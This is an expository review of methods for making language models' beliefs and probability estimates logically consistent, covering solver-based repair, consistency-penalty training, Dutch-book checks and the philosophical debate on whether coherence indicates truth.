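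The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30 percent of them, the solver failed to correct a false belief, either because the model was too confident in it or because there was too little evidence against it. In another 30 percent, the model failed to produce a rule needed for the right answer. About 10 percent involved a bad rule. One such rule was that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

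An earlier method that also uses a model's own explanations raised accuracy much more. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false. They kept the branches of explanation that ended in a statement GPT-3 judged consistently, meaning that it accepted the statement and rejected its negation, or the reverse. A MaxSAT solver then chose the answer. Accuracy rose from 58.1 to 72.5 percent on one set of true-or-false questions, from 54.1 to 69.5 percent on a second and from 60.3 to 85.2 percent on a third.

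Some of this improvement came from an NLI classifier that compared the explanations. Without it, accuracy on the first set was 65.6 percent, and about half the gain was lost. Writing explanations may also have helped in itself, though a majority vote among 20 of GPT-3's answers with explanations reached only 61.4 percent on that set.

### Training a model to follow rules

A solver corrects a model's answers but leaves the model unchanged, so the solver has to run again for every new set of questions. Training can instead penalize answers that break the rules, with the aim of making the model's later answers follow them.

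Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, did this with NLI classifiers. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so the order shouldn't matter. But when a classifier built on BERT found a contradiction in at least one order, about 60 percent of the time it did not find one in the other. The researchers added a penalty to its training:

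penalty = |ln c₁ − ln c₂|,

where c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities of "contradiction" in the two orders. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is ln 4, or about 1.39. If they are equal, the penalty is zero, even if the classifier is wrong both times. Another penalty covered rules about three sentences, such as "if A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C".

In one run with all the labeled training data, the share of order violations on 100,000 new pairs fell from 60 to 24 percent. Average accuracy over three runs stayed level, at 90.2 percent on SNLI and 84.2 percent on MultiNLI, compared with 90.3 and 84.0 percent for a classifier trained for just as long without the penalties.

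The classifier became more consistent partly by finding fewer contradictions. The number of pairs it called neutral in both orders rose from about 39,000 to 73,000, while the number it called contradictory in both orders fell from about 10,700 to 4,000. This may have been an improvement, because the researchers had paired sentences at random and most such pairs are probably neutral. But nobody had labeled these pairs, so we can't tell from the consistency score whether it was. Li and colleagues also found that without any labeled examples, the penalties can push every answer to "neutral", which breaks none of the rules but makes the classifier useless.

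Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, trained a language model on rules about facts. Their penalty, called a semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal". If p is the model's credence that a daffodil is a flower and q is its credence that a daffodil is mortal, the rule fails with probability p(1 − q), so

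penalty = −ln(1 − p(1 − q)).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the penalty is about 0.99. Raising q to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.09. Lowering p to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.07, so the model could get a slightly lower penalty by treating "a daffodil is a flower" as false.

The penalty alone can make a model less factual, so the researchers add known facts. If the training data include the fact that a daffodil is a flower, the penalty becomes −ln(pq), which is small only when the model assigns high probability to both statements.

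They trained the smaller Macaw model on facts about seven animals and plants from BeliefBank and tested it on the other 85. One training set contained the facts that serve as conditions in the rules, such as "a daffodil is a flower". The others were random samples of all the facts.

| Training facts | F1, facts alone | F1, facts and rules | Consistency, facts alone | Consistency, facts and rules |
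|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions only | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Before training, the model had an F1 of 0.81 and a consistency of 0.83. The rules helped most when the facts were incomplete, apparently by making up for the missing ones. With 10 percent of the facts or more, training on facts alone gave a slightly higher F1. Many of the test labels came from those same rules, as in BeliefBank.

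The model scored 0.03 because about nine in ten of the training facts were labeled false, so it learned to call nearly everything false. Its consistency was still 0.72, only 0.11 lower than before training, even though it now rejected almost every true statement.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, extended the method to negations and combinations of rules. In one of their examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. They report that when few facts were known, training with rules made models more consistent and more factual than training on the facts alone.

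Calanzone and colleagues also hope that models will extend what they learn to similar cases. A model that learns that an albatross can fly because it is a bird should infer that a cockerel can fly too. Extending a rule this way is useful only when none of the new cases are exceptions.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

A model can also be trained without hand-made rules or known facts. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used this procedure:

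1. The model writes a set of statements, called seeds.
2. For each seed, it writes further statements that follow from the seed or contradict it.
3. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a program picks the most probable set of labels that contains no conflict.
4. The researchers train the model on these labels.

Suppose the seed is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model gives 0.2 to a consequence, "Australia's parliament meets in Sydney", and 0.9 to a contradicting statement, "Canberra is the capital of Australia". If the seed is true, the consequence must be true and the contradicting statement false, and the probabilities of these labels multiply to 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the best labels for the other two give 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The second product is larger, so the program labels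 the seed false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6. This method is equivalent to weighted MaxSAT, because multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B on 1,371 true and false claims from a dataset called CREAK:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 71.7 |
| Training on seeds only | 80.0 |
| Training on seeds, consequences and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5 |
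| Full method | 83.5 |

The consistency step added 6 points, which is some of the best evidence that a model's own beliefs can correct one another. But training on seeds alone produced 8 of the 12 points gained, and the paper doesn't report the difference between 80.0 and 83.5 percent as statistically significant.

A second test used 250 pairs of similar statements, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The paper reports how often the model got both right, how often it called both true, and its overall accuracy. The other two columns below follow from those figures, assuming the model labeled every statement true or false.

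| Method | Both right (%) | Both called true (%) | Both called false (%) | Both wrong (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.8 | 34.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 | 63.2 |
| Training on contradictions, without consequences | 47.6 | 12.0 | 36.8 | 3.6 | 72.0 |
| Full method | 49.6 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 3.6 | 73.0 |

With the full method, the share of pairs in which the model called both statements true fell by 15 points, but the share in which it called both false rose by 9. Some errors disappeared, and others changed from wrongly accepting a statement to wrongly rejecting one. This change was even clearer after training on contradictions but not consequences. The model then contradicted itself least often, but it rejected both statements in more than a third of the pairs.

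### When a model can improve itself

A model can become more accurate by learning from its own statements. Akyürek and colleagues prove that this will happen for a given question if the model answers the related seed questions correctly with at least some probability p*, and if seeing a correct related answer multiplies its chance of answering the question correctly by at least 1/p* on average.

For example, suppose p* is 0.8 and the model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time. If a correct related answer raises this to at least 75 percent, training on the resulting answers gives an accuracy of at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent, even if every wrong seed leads to a wrong answer. Accuracy therefore doesn't fall, and it rises if either the 0.8 or the 75 percent is exceeded.

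The proof covers a simplified method that skips the consistency step, so it doesn't show that consistency is what improves accuracy. The proof also shows where the method could fail. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, its answers to related questions may also be wrong, which would make p* low and leave few correct answers to help.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model false starting statements to learn, such as that country music began in the United Kingdom, and treated them as certain. They then asked questions whose answers depend on what those statements imply. With ten such statements, the model gave the implied answer only 0.7 percent of the time after ordinary training. Adding consequences that the model had worked out itself raised this to as much as 41.7 percent.

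This ability helps update a model, for example after a country gets a new prime minister. But it works equally well for falsehoods, and the researchers warn that someone could use the method to train a model to spread consistent misinformation. A later method, internal coherence maximization, also trains a model on labels chosen for how well they fit together.

### When errors fall, stay level or move

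The largest gains came when repair added information that the model lacked, through checked rules, known facts or a classifier trained on people's labels. Deductive closure training shows that a model can also improve without a new source of facts, probably because the model contains information that its first answers don't reflect. But the REFLEX results show that when a solver has only the model's own beliefs and rules, accuracy can stay level even if consistency improves a lot.

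Errors are most likely to spread when false beliefs support each other. Suppose a model has learned from old biology textbooks that humans have 48 chromosomes and that a normal human sperm cell carries 24, each with confidence 0.7. It has also learned from one newer article, with confidence 0.9, that humans have 46. Keeping the true belief would mean dropping both false ones, for a total penalty of 1.4. Dropping the true belief carries a penalty of only 0.9, so the solver would drop that one. The model would then be wrong about all three statements, but a developer who looked only at the consistency score would count this as a success.

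A developer can check for this by keeping the original answers and looking up the truth for a random sample of the changed ones. If 70 of 100 changes to true-or-false answers fixed an error, the repair is helping, but if only 40 did, it is doing harm, even if the answers are now more consistent. This takes far less work than labeling every answer. The developer needs a source that supplied neither the model's beliefs nor the rules, because otherwise the check could repeat that source's errors.

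The models in these experiments are several generations old, and current ones are unlikely to make errors as basic as accepting that a poodle is a bathroom. Repair with simple rules would therefore probably fix fewer of their errors. It could still help with specialized subjects, where a model may have learned many individual facts but not how they fit together.

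## What probability theory guarantees when estimates are made coherent

Removing contradictions from true-or-false answers can make them less accurate, but contradictory probabilities can always be made consistent in a way that reduces their total error, whatever the truth turns out to be. This is the strongest formal argument for enforcing consistency, but it depends on how we measure error.

### The Brier score

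The Brier score of a probability estimate is its squared error:

Brier score = (outcome − estimate)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

Statisticians call the score proper because a forecaster expects her best score when she announces the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.6, she expects a score of 0.24 if she announces 0.6 and a slightly worse 0.2425 if she announces 0.65. Absolute error, the distance between estimate and outcome, isn't proper. Predd, Osherson and colleagues calculate in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that announcing 0.65 would improve her expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47.

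### The dominance theorem

A set of estimates is coherent if one probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. Estimates of 0.8 for rain and 0.6 for no rain are incoherent, because they add up to 1.4. Subtracting half of the excess from each estimate gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Error of the rain estimate | Error of the no-rain estimate | Total |
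|---|---|---|---|
| It rains, before repair | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| It rains, after repair | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| It stays dry, before repair | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| It stays dry, after repair | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The repair reduces the total error by 0.08 in both cases, but it always makes one of the two estimates worse. If it rains, for example, the forecaster's estimate for rain is worse because the repair lowered it.

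The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that this works for every incoherent set of estimates, using squared error. Predd and his coauthors' version covers any continuous proper score and has two parts:

- If a set of estimates is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total error in every possible outcome.
- If a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

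In the geometric proof for the Brier score, each pair of estimates is a point on a graph, with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the actual outcome.

The point (0.8, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.4). These two points and either outcome form a right triangle whose longest side runs from the original estimates to the outcome, so the repaired estimates are closer to both outcomes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the repair reduces the squared distance to either outcome by the squared distance between the original and repaired points, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

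With more events, the graph has more dimensions, and the coherent sets of estimates fill the solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. The angle at the nearest coherent point can be wider than a right angle, which makes the gain larger. It can't be narrower than a right angle, because then a short step from that point toward the outcome would reach a coherent point nearer to the original estimates.

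This also explains why true-or-false repair has no such guarantee. A model that fully accepts both a claim and its denial has a total error of 1. A solver that must reject one of them has a total error of 0 if it rejects the false one and 2 if it rejects the true one. The nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has a total error of 0.5 whichever is true. The guaranteed gain comes from using intermediate probabilities, which true-or-false answers don't allow.

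### Why the measure of error matters

Repairing the rain forecast does not reduce its total absolute error. The total is 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it stays dry, both before and after the repair, which only moves error from one estimate to the other. The Brier score still improves because it squares each error, so two equal errors score better than two unequal ones with the same total.

Philosophers have debated which measures of inaccuracy are reasonable. An older argument for coherence is that a person with incoherent beliefs will accept bets that are sure to lose money. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objected that this shows the person is imprudent, but not necessarily that their beliefs represent the world badly. He proposed conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, and argued that under any such measure, every incoherent set of beliefs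 has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the world turns out.

Maher replied in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of those conditions are implausible. Predd and colleagues' theorem doesn't use Joyce's conditions, but it assumes that the total score is the sum of separate scores for each estimate. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that much weaker assumptions are enough. The case for coherence is therefore fairly robust for anyone who accepts that a score should be proper.

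### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers the total error, not the error of each estimate. Someone who needs only the forecast of rain can't be sure that changing it from 0.8 to 0.6 will make it more accurate. No method could guarantee this for an uncertain event, because lowering an estimate increases its error if the event happens, and raising it increases the error if it doesn't. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) includes a formal result on this point, titled "No label-free repair of one question's score".

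The total error can also fall while the only good estimate gets much worse. Suppose a model answers three wordings of the same false claim with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The nearest coherent answer is about 0.63 for all three. The total error falls from 1.63 to 1.20, but the error of the third answer rises from 0.01 to 0.40.

The guarantee also requires the constraints to be true. Suppose a forecaster gives two election candidates chances of 0.4 and 0.3 and leaves 0.3 for a third. A program that requires the first two estimates to sum to 1, as if there were no third candidate, would raise them to 0.55 and 0.45. If the third candidate wins, the total squared error for the first two roughly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.505. An NLI classifier that wrongly labels two compatible statements as contradictory would impose a false constraint of the same kind.

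Even when the constraints are true, the gain may be tiny. For an event and its opposite, the guaranteed gain is half the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two estimates. If they add up to 1.02, the guaranteed gain is only 0.0002.

Finally, the theorem doesn't help with estimates that are coherent but wrong. If a model gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 and its denial 0.1, the total error is 1.62, about twice the worst result for the incoherent rain forecast. A coherence check finds nothing to correct in these estimates because they add up to 1. The second part of the theorem also implies that no change is sure to reduce the error, because a forecaster who doesn't know the truth can't rule out that 0.9 and 0.1 are good estimates.

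### Weighting human forecasters by coherence

The same mathematics can combine estimates from many people. Osherson and Vardi proposed the coherent approximation principle, in which a program finds the coherent set of estimates with the smallest total squared difference from all the individual estimates. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* points out that this is the most likely coherent set if each person's estimate is a coherent value plus random noise. If everyone's estimates are biased in the same direction, that assumption is false and the combined estimates will probably be biased that way too.

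Another option is to give more weight to judges whose own answers are coherent. A judge who says 0.7 for an event and 0.3 for its opposite would count for more than one who says 0.8 and 0.6. This doesn't require a record of the judges' past accuracy, but the dominance theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work. It helps only if coherent judges also tend to be more accurate, perhaps because they are more careful or better with numbers.

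The evidence suggests that giving some judges more weight than others can improve group forecasts. Predd and colleagues (2008) found in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* that weighting by coherence improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Making the estimates coherent gave significantly more accurate results when judges were weighted by their likely credibility than when they were weighted equally.

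*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) extended the approach by using each person's answers to several related questions to set the weights. Similar studies have also used general-knowledge questions, whose answers are already known. These studies compare different people, so they don't show that teaching someone to give coherent answers would make that person more accurate.

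### Betting against a language model

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that language models' probability judgments often departed from the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's.

One way to measure incoherence is to treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, the two tickets together cost $1.40. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so anyone who sells both at that price makes 40 cents whether or not it rains. Economists call this riskless profit arbitrage, and philosophers call the set of bets a Dutch book.

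De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the estimates are incoherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that a search for the most profitable bets therefore tests a given set of answers against everything the laws of probability require. The search doesn't require knowing the outcomes, which makes it attractive for forecasts about events years away.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten kinds of check. One tests whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, equals the probability of both. They scored each violation by how much a trader could be certain to earn from it, and counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as serious as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. OpenAI's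 o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its opposite. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had found the same kind of failures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The team then compared the models' consistency with their Brier scores on questions whose answers were known by then. A positive correlation in this table means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

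| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P or Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency predicted forecasting accuracy overall, but some checks were of little use. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The combined consistency score predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting accuracy.

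In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a stronger relationship. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a certain range. The models' coherence and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But coherence varied far more than accuracy. The guaranteed profit per dollar bet against a model ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

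Coherence also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. Adding a remark such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were the same every time.

### Finding the doubtful answers

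Coherence can also help identify which of a model's answers are likely to be wrong. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models problems such as estimating the chance that a textile plant will close, based on conflicting news reports. In this problem, the correct probability that one newspaper is careful is 0.258. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked each model for these numbers in separate conversations and compared its direct answer with the one its other answers implied.

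The two estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current models are quite coherent on such problems. For all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Some correlation is inevitable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

A low rate of violations can be misleading. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, gave a Qwen model two-step questions. The model's confidence in the whole answer should not exceed its confidence in the second step when it is given the answer to the first. When the researchers measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model broke this rule on 31 percent of questions. When they used the confidence the model stated, it broke the rule on only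 about 5 percent, mainly because it nearly always said it was close to certain.

On a separate set of factual questions, those reports were much less accurate, differing from the actual rate of correct answers by 0.70 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the sampled answers. A different check, adding up the model's confidence in incompatible answers to the same question, did expose them. The model was often nearly certain of several such answers, so the total was far more than 1.

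### Whether enforcing coherence improves forecasts

Paleka's team also built a program to make forecasts more consistent. For each question, it generated related ones, got all the probabilities from GPT-4o mini and adjusted them until a trader could no longer profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

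This doesn't conflict with the dominance theorem, because the theorem covers only the total error for the whole group, and the program kept only the adjusted forecast for the original question. The model's answers to the related questions may also have been worse than its direct answer, in which case the adjustment would pull a good forecast toward bad ones.

Potash's results support the same conclusion. The answer implied by a model's other estimates was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the two were far apart, the implied answer was better 64 percent of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. The gap is therefore a useful warning, but correcting the answer requires knowing which of the two to trust. Finding that out for a particular model requires testing it on questions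 with known answers.

The guaranteed benefit is very small for models whose estimates are already nearly coherent. In the stock experiment, GPT-OSS-120B's estimates were on average within about 0.002 of a coherent set. If each estimate moves by that much, the guaranteed improvement in the average Brier score is at most 0.000004.

Some evidence suggests that enforcing coherence can help extract better estimates from inside a model. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) trained a second network on a model's internal representations of events and their opposites, and required each pair of probabilities to add to 1. The probabilities they recovered were more coherent than the ones the model stated, and close to the true values. The experiment covered only events and their opposites.

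Training for accuracy can also make a model more coherent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3 8B to forecast by rewarding it according to what happened. Its violations on Paleka's checks fell by 15 percent overall, although it became less consistent about events and their opposites. Accuracy and consistency may therefore be correlated partly because training for accuracy improves consistency.

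Andrews suggests using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a similar objective. Andrews stresses that such a penalty can only supplement other training signals, because a perfectly coherent model can have arbitrary beliefs. Even a model that answers 0.5 to every question passes the checks on rewordings and on events and their opposites. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may help explain why the conditional check was the best guide to accuracy.

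## Whether agreement among claims is evidence that they are true

Philosophers who connect coherence with truth usually use "coherence" to mean mutual support among claims, not just consistency with the laws of probability. Suppose one witness says John was at the scene of a robbery, another says he owns the type of gun the robber used, and a third says he deposited a large sum the next day. The three reports are consistent, and each makes the others easier to believe. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this kind of support is evidence that the claims are true.

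### The coherence theory of justification

Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* presents it as an answer to an old problem about reasons. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To know something, a person needs a good reason to believe it.
2. That reason is another belief, which needs a reason too.
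3. The chain of reasons can't go on forever, because nobody has infinitely many beliefs.
4. It can't end in beliefs that need no support, because too few beliefs are certain enough to hold up all the rest.
5. It can't run in a circle, because a belief would then be a reason for itself.
6. Justification therefore doesn't pass along a chain. It belongs to a whole system of beliefs and depends on how well they fit together.

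Foundationalists reject step 4. Many hold that some beliefs, such as those based on perception, have at least weak support of their own.

The best-known defense of coherentism is Laurence BonJour's 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. BonJour required a coherent system to be free of contradictions. He considered a system more coherent if its beliefs have more and stronger connections, and less coherent if it contains isolated groups of beliefs or unexplained facts. He didn't explain how to weigh these criteria against each other.

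### The alternative systems objection

Many incompatible systems of claims can be equally coherent. A novelist can write a detective story in which every clue points to the butler, then rewrite the clues so that they all point to the gardener. The two versions can't both be accurate accounts of one murder, and their coherence gives no reason to prefer either. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, adds that a good novel may be far more coherent than reality.

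BonJour replied that a justified system of beliefs must include observations. People form some beliefs without inference, as when someone glances at a desk and believes there is a red book on it. His Observation Requirement says that a justified system must treat a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs as highly reliable. He also required that somebody actually hold the system and that it stay coherent over the long run, as Hauptli (2013) explains in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. A person who tried to live by an invented system would presumably soon see things that contradicted it.

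*Coherentism Discomposed* (1992) argues that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous, and that the reading compatible with coherentism doesn't guarantee any input from experience.

BonJour came to agree. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (BonJour, 1997), he conceded that a system can contain the beliefs that observations occur and are reliable even if no observation has taken place. Any number of rival systems could contain similar beliefs. To rule them out, a person would need to be directly aware of which beliefs arose spontaneously, and that awareness can't be part of a theory based only on how well beliefs fit together. He still expected the correct theory to give coherence a major role. By 1999, he was calling coherentism "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in *Coherentism*).

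The objection also applies to a language model's explanations. In experiments on tuning compilers (programs that translate code into a form a computer can run), Chacón Sartori found that models often chose changes that worked but gave coherent, wrong explanations of why.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

If coherence needs some outside input, we also need to know how much. In the standard example, given by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis in 1946, several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but together they can make the story very probable, because false witnesses could have told a huge number of other stories and were unlikely to pick the same one.

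Bayes's theorem shows how this works. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, meaning its probability before anyone reports on it. The odds in its favor are then 1 to 4. Each witness would make the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so a report is four times likelier if the claim is true. One report multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even and raises the probability to 0.5. The effect of another report depends on where it comes from:

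| The two reports | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0.8 |
| The second witness copies the first half the time | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 0.6 |
| The second witness always copies the first | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.5 |
| Independent, but neither carries any information | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.2 |

The two reports agree perfectly in every row, so agreement alone can't explain the differences in probability. The probability rises because the witnesses are somewhat reliable, and it rises further the more independent they are. The textbooks that repeated Theophilus Painter's count of 48 chromosomes were mostly not independent, so a hundred of them provided little more evidence than one.

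Here, two reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Olsson points out that someone who doesn't yet know the truth should still expect independent witnesses to agree. If a fairly reliable witness says that Robert is a professional criminal, it becomes more likely that Robert has a gun, and therefore that another witness will say he has one.

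Lewis and BonJour disagreed about the last row of the table. Lewis held that each report must have some credibility of its own for agreement to count as evidence. BonJour argued in 1985 that independence was enough, because truth-telling would eventually be the only available explanation of the agreement. Michael Huemer and later Olsson proved that on the usual definitions Lewis was right. If a report on its own doesn't change the probability of a claim, it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1. The factors for independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports together also leaves the odds unchanged.

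Huemer later stressed in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that the proof depends on that definition of independence. He now prefers other definitions, under which reports that provide no support individually can support a claim together. But he showed only that this can happen, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual definition is far better established because it also underlies much successful work in computer science.

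Lewis also seems to have claimed too much when he suggested that enough coherence makes a story highly probable, however slight the witnesses' credibility. If each report were only 1.1 times likelier when the claim is true, two independent reports would raise the claim's probability from 0.2 to just 0.23, and it would take 30 to pass 0.8. A claim may therefore remain improbable even when two witnesses agree on it completely, and nobody can tell from their agreement alone whether it does.

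### Adding a claim that explains the others

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of beliefs can be less likely to be true. Adding a claim that explains the others increases their mutual support, but the new claim could itself be false, so the chance that all the claims are true goes down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an animal called Tweety. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly, but adding "Tweety is a penguin" explains how both can be true. Suppose someone picks Tweety at random from a zoo with 1,000 animals. Half are birds, and 20 of the birds can't fly, including 15 penguins. The other 500 animals can't fly, except for 20 bats.

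One measure of mutual support, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities:

support = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

A value above 1 means that the claims are true together more often than they would be if they were unrelated.

| | Bird, cannot fly | Bird, cannot fly, penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual support | 0.08 | 4 |
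| Chance that all are true, before any reports | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Chance that all are true, after a report of each claim | 17% | 60% |

The top two rows confirm Klein and Warfield's point. Support rises fiftyfold, while the chance that every claim is true falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. The bottom row shows the main reply, which Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson made in 2002. People have usually heard someone make each claim, or believe it for some reason, and that is evidence too. If a separate, independent witness reports each claim, and a report is ten times more likely when the claim is true, the larger set is also more probable.

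Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replied differently, arguing that what matters is whether particular beliefs are true, not whether a whole system is free of error. In Klein and Warfield's own example, several witnesses saw a Mr. Dunnit commit a murder, but another saw him 200 miles away at the time. A detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin and that the distant witness saw the twin. The detective now has one more belief that could be false, but her belief that Dunnit is guilty has become more probable, and none of her other beliefs has become less probable.

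This is a good reply, but it depends on the evidence for the twin. If the detective had made him up, her beliefs would fit together just as well, but she would have no better reason to think Dunnit guilty. Anyone who repairs a contradiction by adding an explanation takes the same risk.

### The impossibility results

Two theorems show that a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true, even when everything else is equal, including how reliable the sources are. Both theorems assume the favorable conditions in Lewis's example, where the sources are independent and each has some credibility.

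Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare sets of three claims. They list the chances, before any reports, that none of the claims is false, that exactly one is false, and so on, and call these a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃. If a report is k times likelier when its claim is true, then after all three reports

P(all true) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/k + a₂/k² + a₃/k³).

Their example has two sets that start with the same chance of being entirely true:

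| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Chance that all are true if k = 2 | 17% | 15% |
| Chance that all are true if k = 10 | 61% | 65% |

With good sources, it is very unlikely that two or three claims are false. The main remaining risk is that one claim is false, which is less likely in set B, so B is more probable. With poor sources, the chance of two false claims still matters, and it is much larger in set B, so A is more probable. Whichever set is called more coherent, there is therefore a case in which it is less probable than the other.

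The result rests on four assumptions:

- Coherence is a property of whole sets of claims.
- It depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not on who reports them.
- Any two sets can be ranked by coherence.
- The more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

These can't all be true. Bovens and Hartmann think the third is the weakest, because it may make no sense to ask which of two complicated sets of claims is more coherent.

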